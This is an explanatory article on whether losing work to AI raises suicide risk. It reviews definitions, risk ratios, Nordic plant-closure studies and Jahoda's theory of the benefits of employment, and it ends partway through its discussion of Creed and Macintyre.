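# Losing Work to AI and the Risk of Self-Harm: Evidence, Historical Comparisons and Measurement

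## The question, the terms and the argument

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do much of the writing, programming, translation and clerical work that people do for pay. As employers adopt these systems, some workers may lose their jobs, and others may keep theirs while the market price of their skills falls. Psychiatrists, economists and policy writers have begun to ask whether these losses raise the risk of suicide or self-harm.

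There is good reason to worry that losing work to AI could raise the risk of self-harm. Researchers have studied layoffs, factory closures and long-term unemployment for decades, and have generally found more suicide among people who lost work than among people who kept it. Hardly anyone has yet studied people who lost work to AI, so the case depends for now on how closely this kind of loss resembles the earlier kinds. Most people who lose work do not harm themselves, and suicide almost always has several contributing causes. Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide, or is worried about someone else, can call or text 988, and findahelpline.com lists services in other countries.

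### What researchers count

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in its *Definitions*, defines suicide as a death that results from a person's own act with some intent to die. A suicide attempt is a non-fatal act with the same intent, whether or not an injury follows. Suicidal ideation means thinking about, considering or planning suicide. Self-harm is a wider category, which NICE defines in *Terms used in this guideline*, the glossary of a clinical guideline for England, as any deliberate injury to oneself whatever its purpose, including acts by people who had no wish to die. The line between the categories depends on intent, which is hard to establish. In guidance from 2011, CDC staff acknowledged that a person's own view of their intent can change within a few hours.

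Researchers who study work also often measure depression and life satisfaction. Depression is a mental disorder, which they identify from a diagnosis or from a score on a symptom questionnaire. Life satisfaction is a person's answer to a survey question about how well their life is going, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. A survey of a few thousand people is large enough to study both, but too small to study suicide, because about one suicide would be expected in a year among 5,000 working-age Americans.

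Far more people think about suicide than die by it. According to CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics*, an estimated 14.3 million adults in the United States seriously thought about suicide in 2024, 2.2 million attempted it, and 48,824 people died, or roughly 290 adults with serious thoughts for every death. The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) reports three attempts by women for each attempt by a man, but nearly four deaths among men for each death of a woman, so whether a study counts attempts or deaths determines which sex it mostly covers.

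For these reasons, a finding about one outcome does not carry over to another. Magnusson Hanson, Madsen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 long-term studies of working life in *Employment and working conditions and risk of suicidal behaviors*. They left out suicidal ideation because it need not involve intent to die and may have different risk factors. One Swedish study in their review followed 65,571 workers and recorded who felt under threat of dismissal. Those workers died by suicide at about one and a half times the rate of the other workers, but attempted suicide at practically the same rate. Both estimates are imprecise, so the real difference between them may be small.

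Studies of ideation are the easiest to misread, because they measure suicidal thoughts and not deaths. Amiri and Khan (2026), in *Occupational risk factors for suicide*, pooled eight studies and found that the odds of suicidal thoughts were 1.5 times as high among workers with insecure jobs. *The effect of unemployment on suicidal ideation among men*, a study of Australian men during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that ideation was 177% higher among the unemployed. Specialists disagree about how far findings on suicidal thoughts apply to deaths. *Exploring risk and protective factors which distinguish suicidal and self-harm behaviours*, a 2025 review of research on young people, draws on earlier work in which depression did more to distinguish people with suicidal thoughts from people without them than to distinguish those who acted on such thoughts from those who did not. In *Identifying differences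 between those with suicidal ideation-with-action, compared to ideation alone*, however, the same risk factors were associated with both having suicidal thoughts and acting on them, although the researchers recorded only whether a factor was present and not how severe it was.

### Ways of losing work

Displacement means losing a job because the employer no longer needs the work, not because of anything the worker did. A translator is displaced when her agency switches to machine translation and closes her department. Unemployment means having no job while looking for one. The translator is also unemployed if she is still looking for work three months later, but not if she started at another firm the following Monday.

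Job insecurity is the fear or expectation of losing a job one still has, as with a call-center worker whose employer is testing an AI system on the calls he answers. A person can also fail to be hired at all. A graduate who cannot find a first job because firms have stopped recruiting juniors does not appear in layoff records. A person's skills can also lose economic value without a change of job, as when an illustrator keeps all her clients but at half her old fee. If the number of working illustrators falls year after year, the occupation is in decline, even if no employer has dismissed anyone.

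Researchers do not always distinguish between these things. Magnusson Hanson and colleagues included studies of job loss, which is an event, and excluded studies of unemployment, which is a state. But they classified one Chinese study under job insecurity when it covered a set of events at work, including being fired, a pay cut and a conflict with the boss. Two studies with the same label may therefore describe quite different experiences.

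Whether talking to an AI chatbot can harm a person in distress is a different question, because the possible cause is the conversation rather than the loss of work. The conversation could harm or help someone whose job AI has never affected.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting more suicide among people who lose work to AI comes down to four premises:

1. AI takes away people's work, or the value of that work.
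2. Involuntary loss of work raises the risk of suicide.
3. Loss of work to AI resembles earlier losses of work in the ways that matter for this risk.
4. Existing protections, such as unemployment benefits and health care, do not cancel the effect.

If all four are true, people who lose their work to AI face a higher risk of suicide. The argument does not cover the illustrator on half pay, because she has not lost her work. Covering her requires a further claim, that a fall in the value of a person's skills is itself harmful even while they keep their job. Evidence about layoffs cannot establish that claim.

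The premise about involuntary loss is a claim about cause. A higher suicide rate among people who lost jobs is not enough to establish it, because people already in poor health may be more likely to lose their jobs. Researchers call this selection, and they try to reduce it by studying closures of whole workplaces. The premise about resemblance could be wrong in either direction, since losing work to AI might be easier or harder to bear than a factory closure.

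The premise about protections is easier to support than it appears. Many of the studies of earlier job loss come from countries that already had unemployment insurance and public health care, so any effect the researchers found there occurred despite those protections. A critic would have to show that protections have since improved, or that they work better for people who lose work to AI. Even if the argument is sound, it supports a conclusion only about the risk to each person. The number of additional deaths would also depend on how many people lose their work, which is a question about the labor market.

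Two published statements of the claim differ in how much of this argument they contain. *Artificial Intelligence, Job Loss, and the Psychiatric Significance of Work* (2026), a commentary in *Psychiatric Times*, a magazine for psychiatrists, addresses every premise. The writer sees a very high risk that new jobs will not appear fast enough to absorb displaced workers, and cites earlier research linking unemployment with depression, substance use, self-harm and suicide. On protections, the writer argues that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would meet only one of the many psychological needs that work meets. The commentary contains no data on workers displaced by AI.

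The commentary's argument also has two weak points. First, the writer mentions suicide when discussing the past effects of unemployment, but the outcomes predicted for AI are depression, anxiety, identity disturbance and social fragmentation. A reader may easily assume that the prediction includes suicide, although the writer never says so. Second, the writer describes AI as a qualitatively new threat because it takes over mental capacities that only humans had, yet all the evidence for harm comes from older kinds of job loss. The more AI differs from what came before, the less that evidence can prove. The writer could reply that AI changes how many people lose work and how easily they find more, but not the experience of losing it. The commentary does not make that reply, which would need its own evidence.

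Aziz, who teaches international relations at New York University, makes a looser case in *The overlooked global risk of the AI precariat*, a 2025 article for the World Economic Forum. The economist Guy Standing used the word precariat in 2011 for a class of people whose lives are insecure. Aziz foresees an "AI precariat" that loses occupational identity as well as income. The precedents are Britain after the decline of coal and American towns that lost their industry, where, in Aziz's account, mental health worsened for many people and addiction rose. Aziz writes about mental health but never mentions suicide, so citing the article as a warning about suicide goes beyond what it claims.

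Aziz's evidence that AI takes away work consists of forecasts, employers' stated plans and figures for AI exposure, such as an International Monetary Fund estimate that 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed. AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do, so a high score does not show that anyone was replaced. Aziz also proposes an "AI Anxiety Index" to track how displacement affects well-being across societies. The proposal is sensible, and the need for it suggests that good measurements do not yet exist.

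### Rates and ratios

Any claim about a raised risk needs a baseline rate. *Suicide data*, from the World Health Organization (WHO), puts deaths by suicide worldwide at 727,000 in 2021, the latest year with estimates. The figure is partly modeled, because only 86 of the 183 countries covered have death records good enough for WHO to use directly. The other 97 account for about 61% of the deaths. Rates per 100,000 people vary widely between regions, as UN News (2025) reported from the same estimates, and between groups within one country. The global rate in the table comes from *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), a notice from the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP).

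| Population | Year | Deaths by suicide per 100,000 people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2021 | 8.9 | IASP |
| Africa | 2021 | 11.5 | UN News |
| Europe | 2021 | 10.1 | UN News |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 2021 | 4.0 | UN News |
| United States, all ages | 2024 | 14.4 | American Association of Suicidology |
| United States, men | 2024 | 23.2 | American Association of Suicidology |
| United States, women | 2024 | 5.7 | American Association of Suicidology |
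| United States, ages 25–34 | 2024 | 17.2 | American Association of Suicidology |
| United States, ages 45–54 | 2024 | 18.8 | American Association of Suicidology |

The American figures are crude rates, or deaths divided by population. The world rate is age-standardized, meaning it is reweighted to a common mix of ages so that countries with older and younger populations can be compared. *Suicide Deaths*, from the American health policy organization KFF, gives an age-adjusted US rate of 13.7 for 2024, compared with the crude rate of 14.4.

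Recent suicide counts also change after publication. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, used records processed by May 2026 and counted 48,789 deaths by suicide in 2025, 35 fewer than in 2024. They cautioned that late reports would probably raise the totals for some causes of death. By September, KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) put the 2025 total nearly 250 above the 2024 total.

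Absolute risk is the chance of an event, and relative risk is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. Suppose that 18 in every 100,000 workers die by suicide in a year, which is close to the American rate between the ages of 25 and 64, and that losing a job doubles the risk. The relative risk is then 2, and the absolute risk rises from 18 to 36 in 100,000. Of every 100,000 people who lost a job, 99,964 would not die by suicide that year. Among a million such people, there would be 180 additional deaths. Doubling the risk adds more deaths where the starting rate is higher. At the American rates for 2024, it would add about 23 deaths per 100,000 men and about 6 per 100,000 women.

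A hazard ratio is similar to a relative risk, but it compares how fast events occur in two groups during a follow-up period. At each moment it counts only the people still under observation who have not yet had the event. The Swedish figure of 1.49 for suicide among workers under threat of dismissal is a hazard ratio. Many studies report an odds ratio instead, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For an event as rare as suicide, the odds ratio and the relative risk are almost equal, but they differ more for common outcomes. If 10% of employed people and 20% of unemployed people have suicidal thoughts, the relative risk is 2 but the odds ratio is 2.25. This is one more reason not to compare a ratio for suicidal thoughts with a ratio for deaths.

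Each of these estimates has a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference between the groups. In the Swedish study, the interval for suicide runs from 1.01 to 2.20, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no increase to more than a doubling. For attempts, the ratio is 1.03 and the interval is 0.86 to 1.24, which includes 1.

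Magnusson Hanson and colleagues pooled two studies of job loss and suicide and obtained a relative risk of 2.27, with an interval from 1.12 to 4.61. Applying this to a starting rate of 18 deaths per 100,000 gives a best estimate of about 41, with a range from 20 to 83. The interval accounts only for chance, so the whole range may be too high if people in poor health are more likely to lose their jobs.

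### How the studies work

In a cohort study, researchers follow a group of people over time and compare those who had an experience, such as losing a job, with those who did not. The Swedish study is an example. Suicide is so rare that a cohort usually needs tens of thousands of members, or a national register, to be informative.

In a case-control study, researchers compare people who died by suicide with similar people who did not, and count how many in each group had lost a job beforehand. This needs far fewer people than a study that starts with job loss. But where the information comes from interviews, relatives must answer for the person who died, and they may search their memories harder than relatives of the living do.

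A difference-in-differences study compares how much an outcome changed in two groups. If the suicide rate rose by 3 per 100,000 in towns that lost a factory and by 1 per 100,000 in towns that did not, the estimated effect of the closures is an increase of 2 per 100,000. The method assumes that, without the closures, the rate would have changed by the same amount in both sets of towns.

An event study lines up people or places by the date of an event and estimates the outcome separately for each year before and after it. If the affected group was already getting worse before the event, the event cannot be the whole explanation. The evidence that the event caused the change is much stronger if the affected and unaffected groups followed similar trends until that date and diverged afterwards.

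An instrumental variable is something that changes people's exposure to a cause but has no other connection with the outcome. The date on which a good AI translation tool became available in a given language might serve as one, because it affects how much work translators lose and probably doesn't affect their health in any other way. Researchers then use only the part of the job loss that the date predicts to estimate the effect on health. The method's weakness is that data can show that the instrument changes the exposure, but researchers have to argue that it affects health in no other way.

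## Does losing a job raise the risk of suicide?

In a recent review, Magnusson Hanson and colleagues estimated a relative risk of suicide of 2.27 after involuntary job loss, but the estimate depends on two small studies, one of which sampled only psychiatric patients. They rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate, higher than for any other working condition they examined. Nordic research on plant closures, which the review does not include, provides better evidence.

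### Where the figure of 2.27 comes from

The reviewers found three studies of job loss and suicide, all case-control. One, with 638 people in Estonia and Germany, showed a clear association, but the reviewers rated its quality as poor and could not calculate a ratio from it. The other two gave ratios of 2.94 (a Danish study of 170 people) and 1.60 (an Australian study of 307 people).

They combined the two studies by inverse-variance pooling, which gives more weight to more precise studies. The calculation uses the natural logarithm of each ratio, because a doubling and a halving of the risk are equally far from no effect on a log scale. Each study's standard error is calculated from the width of its confidence interval, and the study's weight is 1 divided by the square of that standard error. The Danish interval runs from 1.16 to 7.46, and the logarithms of those limits are 0.148 and 2.010.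 The distance between them is 3.92 standard errors, so one standard error is 0.475 and the weight is 4.44.

| Study | Ratio | Logarithm | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2.94 | 1.078 | 0.475 | 4.44 |
| Australia | 1.60 | 0.470 | 0.555 | 3.25 |

The pooled logarithm is (4.44 × 1.078 + 3.25 × 0.470) ÷ 7.69, or 0.821, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.27. Its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of 7.69, or 0.361, which gives the published interval of 1.12 to 4.61. The Danish study supplies 58% of the weight. Without it, only the Australian estimate remains. Its interval of 0.54 to 4.75 is compatible with anything from a large fall in risk to a nearly fivefold rise.

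*Risk factors of suicide in inpatients and recently discharged patients* (Høyer, Licht and Mortensen, 2009) studied people admitted to Danish hospitals in 1994 and 1995 with affective disorders, the group of illnesses that includes depression and bipolar disorder, although the review lists the sample as "general population". Among these patients, losing a job in the year before admission was associated with about three times the risk of suicide during the stay or shortly after discharge. This can help psychiatrists decide which patients need the closest follow-up, but it is weak evidence about workers in general. The order of events is also uncertain, since worsening depression can make someone lose a job and then lead to a hospital admission. And because these patients' baseline risk was already very high, multiplying the suicide rate of the general population by 2.27 mixes two very different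 groups.

The Australian study covered young adults, so neither study sampled the workforce as a whole. An earlier review, *Long-Term Unemployment and Suicide* (Milner, Page and LaMontagne, 2013), dealt with this problem by excluding from its pooled estimate a study that covered only people with a previous psychiatric admission.

The moderate rating also deserves less confidence than it seems to. Magnusson Hanson and colleagues used a grading system in which observational evidence starts at "low", and they raised the evidence on job loss one level because the effect was large. Most of the effect's size comes from the Danish patients. A large ratio is also what we would expect if illness caused both the job loss and the death, so its size alone is a weak reason for confidence.

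### Selection, and what a closure does about it

Selection can produce a substantial risk ratio even if job loss does no harm. Suppose that 5% of workers have a serious illness that multiplies their risk of suicide by ten, and that ill workers are three times as likely as others to lose their jobs. Ill workers will then make up about 14% of those who lose a job, and the risk in that group will be about 1.5 times the risk in the whole workforce, even though losing the job changed nobody's risk.

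There is evidence that people already in difficulty are more likely to lose their jobs, which would account for some of the higher mortality among unemployed people. *A Systematic Review on Health Resilience to Economic Crises* summarizes research by Martikainen and colleagues that compared employed and unemployed Finns before and during the severe recession of the early 1990s. Unemployed people were more likely to die than employed people in both periods, but the gap was smaller in 1994, when unemployment was very high, than in 1989. People already in difficulty make up a smaller share of those who lose jobs in a deep recession, because many healthy people lose theirs too. Mortality was also lower among people who had lost jobs at workplaces that closed or shrank substantially than among those who had lost jobs at stable ones, as one would expect if dismissal from a stable workplace often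 reflects the person's existing difficulties.

When a whole plant closes, healthy and ill workers lose their jobs together. A later difference in deaths between them and workers elsewhere is therefore much more likely to come from the job loss than when the employer chooses whom to dismiss. Some selection remains, because workers with good prospects may see the closure coming and leave early, and failing firms may have employed less healthy people from the start. A mass layoff that spares part of the workforce is a weaker test, because the employer still decides who stays.

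### Suicide after a plant closure

The most informative study on this question, *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011), uses Danish national registers that link every worker to a workplace and every resident to hospital and death records. The sample includes 33,070 men aged 20 to 60 who worked full-time at private plants that closed between 1986 and 2002. All had at least a year in the job and a steady work history. The comparison group was 629,902 observations of similar men at plants that were neither closing nor shrinking.

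Browning and Heinesen did not count a plant as closed if it had merely changed owner, merged with another plant, or sent at least 40% of its workers to newly established plants. They counted everyone employed at a plant before its largest round of job cuts, including the few who stayed until it shut. When they counted only the men who left in the year of those cuts, the estimated effects on health were slightly larger. They suggest that the plants may have let less healthy workers go first.

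Men at closing plants had, on average, spent less time in the job, worked at smaller and younger plants, and lived more often in areas of high unemployment than men in the comparison group. To adjust for this, the researchers used 56 characteristics, including earlier earnings, sickness benefits and hospital stays, to estimate each man's chance of being at a plant about to close. They then gave more weight to men in the comparison group with a higher estimated chance, so that a man with a 20% chance counted nearly five times as much as a man with a 5% chance. After weighting, the groups were almost identical on every characteristic. They also had similar rates of earlier hospital treatment for suicide attempts, which the researchers had not used in the weighting.

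Some selection remained even among closures. Over the first four years, weighting for 56 recorded characteristics lowered the ratio for suicide from 2.11 to 1.86 and the ratio for deaths from all causes from 1.54 to 1.36. Differences that the registers do not record, such as drinking that never led to a hospital stay, could account for some of the remaining excess. But the weighting removed only about a fifth of the excess in suicide, so it seems unlikely that unrecorded differences would account for all of the rest.

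| Years from the November before the closure | Relative risk of suicide (95% interval) | Deaths by suicide per 100,000 displaced men | Deaths by suicide per 100,000 comparison men | Relative risk of death from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.31 (1.64–11.37) | 45 | 11 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 1.86 (1.19–2.92) | 106 | 57 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 1.28 (0.95–1.72) | 188 | 147 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 1.13 (0.87–1.47) | 311 | 275 | 1.10 |

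The figures are cumulative, so each row includes the deaths in the rows above it. The first row covers the year of the closure, when the displaced men died by suicide at more than four times the rate of the comparison men. That estimate has a wide interval because it rests on only 15 deaths. The gap between the groups was 34 deaths per 100,000 after one year and 49 after four, and it was no larger after ten or twenty. By the tenth year, the data were compatible with no difference.

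Suicide was rare among displaced men even over the four years in which the effect was clearest, when 106 of every 100,000 died by suicide. Hospital treatment for suicide attempts also rose, to about one and a half times the comparison rate over the first three years, and this effect also faded.

Cancer deaths are a rough check on the method, because losing a job should not cause many of them within a few years. If the men at closing plants had already been in worse health, they should also have died of cancer more often. The four-year ratio for cancer was 1.15 (interval 0.97 to 1.38), so a small difference in underlying health is possible, but it could not explain the ratio of 1.86 for suicide.

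An earlier study by Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie used the same approach with Swedish registers. According to Browning and Heinesen's summary, it found that men's risk of suicide rose by close to the Danish 86% in the first four years after a closure, and it found no effect on mortality after that. In a second analysis, of non-fatal hospital stays over 12 years, Eliason and Storrie found more admissions for self-harm among displaced workers. Because the number of suicides in any one study is small, the agreement between the two countries is stronger evidence than either estimate alone.

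The Finnish evidence covers many more people, including women. Zellers, Azzi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally-informative analyses of the effect of job displacement*, followed 590,823 private-sector employees, 43% of them women, from the recession of the early 1990s until 2020. Plant closures or layoffs of at least half the workforce displaced 114,257 of them between 1990 and 1994. The displaced workers had a higher risk of suicide over every follow-up period, from 10 to 30 years. *The Long-term Effects of Finland's Recession of the 1990s on Mortality*, a brief from the Finnish economic research institute ETLA, lists suicide among the most affected causes of death, along with alcohol-related disease, accidents and violence.

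These Finnish results are consistent with the fading effect in Denmark. Each follow-up period starts in 1990, so a higher total after 30 years could come entirely from extra deaths in the first few years.

The Finnish design is weaker than the Danish one in one respect. Zellers and colleagues adjusted for sex, age, education, marital status and children, but not for earlier illness, and their mass layoffs left employers some choice of whom to keep. As a check, they included causes of death that job loss should not affect. Deaths from dementia and endocrine disorders did not differ between displaced workers and the comparison group, but deaths from infectious and respiratory disease did. A further analysis found higher mortality among displaced workers from lung cancer and from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition that smoking often causes. These workers may have smoked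 more after losing their jobs, or they may have smoked more beforehand, in which case the two groups differed from the start.

### Deaths from all causes

There is more research on job loss and overall mortality than on job loss and suicide, but a rise in overall deaths is not evidence of a rise in suicide, because most of the additional deaths may have other causes. Browning and Heinesen estimated that for every 10,000 men who lost their jobs, there were 36 additional deaths over four years, including 12 from heart attack or stroke, five from alcohol-related disease and five from suicide.

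In the Finnish study, the hazard ratio for death from any cause was 1.17 up to 2000 and 1.09 up to 2020. In Pennsylvania, Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that displaced workers still had a 10% to 15% higher annual risk of death twenty years after a mass layoff. Browning and Heinesen compared the American effects with the Danish ones and found them about twice as large. Losing a job may also affect the worker's household. VATT's *Study: Job displacement increases mortality risk* (2020), a press release from another Finnish research institute, reports higher mortality among the partners of workers who lost their jobs in closures.

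*Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022* (Yu, Kezios and colleagues, 2025) used a long-running national survey to count how many jobs each of 7,234 Americans had lost to layoffs between 1979 and 2012, then tracked deaths from any cause over the next ten years. People with one layoff had about 19 more deaths per 10,000 person-years than people with none, where a person-year is one person followed for one year. People with two or more layoffs had about 33 more than people with none.

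That is roughly 190 and 330 additional deaths per 100,000 people a year, many times the American suicide rate, so most of these deaths must have had causes other than suicide. Both intervals come close to zero. Ordinary layoffs are also more subject to selection than closures, and someone laid off by several employers may well have been in poor health beforehand. The study therefore adds little evidence on suicide, though it suggests that repeated layoffs are associated with more harm than a single one.

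Some results show no harm from job loss. In 2006, Browning, Anne Møller Danø and Heinesen found no significant effect of displacement on hospital stays for stress-related diseases of the circulation and digestion. They used a smaller dataset than the 2011 study, included workers whose plants had shrunk as well as those whose plants had closed, and did not restrict the sample to men with steady work. The 2011 study also found no short-run rise in hospital stays for circulatory disease, although deaths from it rose by 54% over four years. Hospital records can miss the most serious cases, since some of the men who died of heart attacks and strokes never reached a hospital. Neither result concerns suicide, so neither contradicts the finding that suicides rose after displacement.

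A more relevant null result comes from Eliason and Storrie, who found that displaced Swedish men were no more likely than others to be hospitalized for mental illness, although displaced women were. Browning and Heinesen, with more data, found that such admissions rose among displaced Danish men, by 61% in the year of the closure. In Finland, workers who lost their jobs in 1994 showed no increase in mortality, while those who lost them in 1990 or 1991 showed the largest increase, possibly because people displaced in 1994 were looking for work as the economy recovered.

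### Losing the job and staying out of work

The shock of losing a job and the months without one could each raise the risk of suicide, and closure studies capture a mixture of both. Most of the Danish men found a new job immediately, and closure raised the share who were unemployed at any point that year by 19 percentage points. Since the increase in suicide was largest in that year, long unemployment cannot be the whole explanation. The deaths may still have been mostly among the minority who did not find work immediately, but the published figures do not separate the two groups.

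Classen and Dunn (2012), in *The effect of job loss and unemployment duration on suicide risk*, tried to separate the effect of losing a job from that of staying unemployed, using monthly data from American states for 1996 to 2005. They compared the number of suicides in each state with the number of people unemployed for various lengths of time and the number who lost jobs in mass layoffs. Mass layoffs were related to suicide among both men and women. The number unemployed for less than five weeks, their general measure of recent job loss, was not related to suicide in either sex. In Milner and colleagues' summary of the duration results, suicides among men rose with the number out of work for 15 to 26 weeks but not with the number out for longer, while among women the relationship appeared for unemployment of any length beyond five weeks.

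The contrast between ordinary job loss and mass layoffs makes sense. Many people who have been unemployed for a few weeks will soon start another job, whereas people who lose work in a mass layoff must compete with their former colleagues for the remaining jobs nearby. However, the data are for whole states, so they cannot show that the people who died had lost their jobs.

*Widening the knowledge of non-employment as a risk factor for suicide* followed individuals using Norwegian register data. Among men who were unemployed and looking for work, the odds of suicide were 1.79 times those of employed men in the first three months and 2.38 times between 12 and 18 months, though this rise could be due to chance. Between 18 and 24 months, the ratio fell to 0.76 (interval 0.36 to 1.61), so the data do not show that risk keeps growing with time. The researchers did not control for mental illness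 in these estimates, and a man who is too ill to work may also take longer to find a job.

Milner and colleagues pooled six cohort studies from Nordic registers and found that unemployed people had a relative risk of suicide of 1.70 compared with employed people. The relative risk was 2.50 in studies that followed people for less than five years and 1.21 in studies that followed them for 12 to 16 years. They suggest that the danger is greatest in the early years and that people may then get used to unemployment.

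Their figures cannot show that, as the reviewers acknowledge, because most of the original studies recorded unemployment at the start and reported little about employment afterwards. The reviewers therefore treated years of follow-up as years out of work, though many people in the long studies had probably found jobs again. The long studies also adjusted for earlier mental illness, and people who died in the first years could not add to the later figures. The decline from 2.50 to 1.21 therefore reflects time since unemployment was recorded more than time spent unemployed, and it fits the Danish pattern of an early peak that fades.

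### From a ratio to a number of deaths

Classen and Dunn estimate one additional suicide for every 4,200 men who become unemployed in a mass layoff, or about 24 per 100,000 such men. *Joblessness and suicide*, a post in the newsletter Schooling in Socialist America, quotes the passage that gives the 1-in-4,200 estimate.

That estimate of 24 is almost the same as the 23 deaths that a doubled risk would add at the 2024 suicide rate for American men. The match is partly luck, because Classen and Dunn's data end in 2005 and their estimate counts deaths per layoff, while the national rate counts deaths per year and includes boys and retired men. Some of the additional deaths in a state with many layoffs may also have been among people who kept their jobs, in which case 24 is too high for people who lost theirs. Still, the estimate suggests that "about double" is a reasonable rough figure for American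 men after a mass layoff. Regmi found that, in US counties, more generous unemployment insurance reduced the number of suicides after mass layoffs.

In the year of the closure, displaced Danish men had 34 more suicides per 100,000 than the comparison men, against the American excess of 24 found by Classen and Dunn. The Danish result sounds more than twice as bad as the American one when expressed as a ratio, since suicide was 4.31 times as common among the displaced men. That ratio is high partly because the comparison men were steady workers with a low suicide rate, about 11 per 100,000 that year. Applying it to the general suicide rate for American men would predict 77 additional deaths per 100,000, more than double what Browning and Heinesen observed.

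### Who is most at risk

The closure studies provide more evidence by age on deaths from all causes than on suicide. In Denmark, the increase in mortality over ten years was 28% for men under 50 and 11% for men aged 50 to 60. In Finland, the proportional increase was also largest for the youngest workers, those born between 1959 and 1969. But because older men die more often anyway, the smaller proportional increase produced more additional deaths among them, about 100 per 10,000 Danish men aged 50 to 60 over those ten years, compared with about 26 per 10,000 among those aged 20 to 39.

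Studies of suicidal behavior in young people give imprecise estimates. Milner and colleagues describe a New Zealand study of people under 25 in which those with more than six months of unemployment were 1.72 times as likely to attempt suicide as those with none, after adjustment for mental disorders, with a confidence interval of 0.89 to 3.32.

Men probably account for more of the additional deaths by suicide after job loss, because their baseline rate in the United States is about four times that of women. It is less clear whether the proportional increase differs between the sexes. The Danish closure study covered only men. In Norway, the odds of suicide were clearly higher for unemployed men in every period up to 18 months, while for women only the odds ratio for 6 to 12 months, 2.51, was distinguishable from no effect. So few women in the Norwegian data died by suicide that the other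 estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect. Classen and Dunn found an association between mass layoffs and suicide in both sexes.

Among Danish men with at least three years at the plant, hospital treatment for suicide attempts rose more than in the full sample, to about 1.7 times the comparison rate over the first two years. In Finland, the proportional effect of job loss on mortality was much the same at every level of education.

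Earlier illness matters a great deal, but the risk can rise without it. The Danish men in the closure study had good work records, and hardly any had been in hospital for a mental disorder three to five years before, yet their risk rose. In the year of the closure, deaths in which doctors recorded a mental disorder as a contributing cause were five times as common among them as among the comparison men, though that figure is based on 12 deaths. Browning and Heinesen suggest that the acute stress of a closure may bring on depression or psychosis in vulnerable people.

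For people in psychiatric care, the same ratio means many more deaths because their baseline risk is so high. Høyer and colleagues found that a previous suicide attempt raised the risk about fivefold and a recent job loss about threefold. Patients who had improved during their hospital stay had about a third of the risk of those who had not, and patients taking antidepressants had about a third of the risk of those not taking them. Treatment may not explain all of these differences, since patients who respond to it may have been less ill in the first place. Høyer and colleagues nonetheless concluded that better treatment may be a key to preventing suicide in this group, and that patients who leave hospital with little or no improvement need particular attention.

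## Why the loss of work can harm people

Suicides rose after plant closures even in Denmark, where people who lose their jobs can draw benefits. The closure studies do not show which part of losing a job causes the harm. A job provides income, but also a routine, colleagues and a role that others recognize. If the lost income causes most of the harm, governments could prevent most of it by replacing the wages people lose to AI, but if the other losses matter more, people could suffer even on a full income.

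### Marienthal, Jahoda and Fryer

The argument goes back to Marienthal, an Austrian textile town near Vienna whose only factory closed in 1930, leaving 1,200 people without work. In late 1931, a team that included the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld began studying the residents. Otto Bauer, who led the Austrian Social Democrats, had suggested the town to settle a dispute over whether long unemployment makes people apathetic or revolutionary. Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, points out that later readers mostly overlooked these political origins.

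The Marienthal study found apathy among families who had lost their work. It classed 69% of families as resigned, 23% as unbroken and 8% as broken. The broken families no longer looked after their children or kept up appearances. Of 100 men, 88 carried no watch, and residents read very few newspapers or books. Children in Marienthal asked for Christmas presents worth 1.50 schillings on average, against 4 schillings in villages with less unemployment. But the families had lost their work and their wages at the same time, so the study could not show which loss caused the apathy.

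Jahoda later turned these observations into a theory. Wages are the manifest benefit of a job, the one people mention when someone asks why they work. A job also has five latent benefits, which nobody designed it to provide:

- Time structure is the division of the day, week and year into working and free time.
- Social contact means regular dealings with people outside the family.
- Collective purpose is the sense of being useful to others as part of a shared effort.
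- Status is the respect that other people attach to having a job.
- Activity is what people do because a job sets them goals. Jahoda thought that most people drift into idleness without goals from outside.

Jahoda regarded all five as psychological needs and thought that hobbies or volunteering could rarely replace a job in meeting them, as Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*. If a translator lost her job to AI but kept receiving her full salary, she would still be likely to suffer on Jahoda's theory, because the salary would not replace her colleagues, her working week or her standing.

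In 1986 the psychologist David Fryer replied that poverty explained the harm better. Hoare and Machin, in *Self-Esteem, Affectivity, and Deprivation*, summarize his argument that people want to direct their own lives, and that a lack of money makes it difficult or impossible to plan a meaningful future. On this theory the translator should be mostly all right if she can count on the salary, but she still cannot plan if the government might cancel it next year.

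Jahoda did take money into account. The unemployed Welsh people she studied in 1937 and 1938 were much less distressed than the people of Marienthal. According to Burchell and Wood in *Unemployment and well-being*, she attributed this mainly to their larger and more permanent benefits. She also came to accept that people try to shape their own lives, though only within the limits that society sets. Fryer also complained that she paid little attention to the quality of jobs, but she did acknowledge in 1981 that a job can have too rigid a timetable, or too little status, to do a person much good. The two theories still differ on how much harm remains once a person's lost income has been replaced.

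### How much of the harm comes from money

Creed and Macintyre (2001), in *The relative effects of deprivation of the latent and manifest benefits*, tested the two theories together by asking 248 unemployed people about their well-being, finances and access to each latent benefit. Financial strain accounted for the largest share of the differences in well-being. Status was the most important latent benefit, followed by time structure and collective purpose. Creed and Macintyre write in their summary that all five latent benefits contributed, but Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, report that social contact and activity did not predict well-being in the 2001 study.

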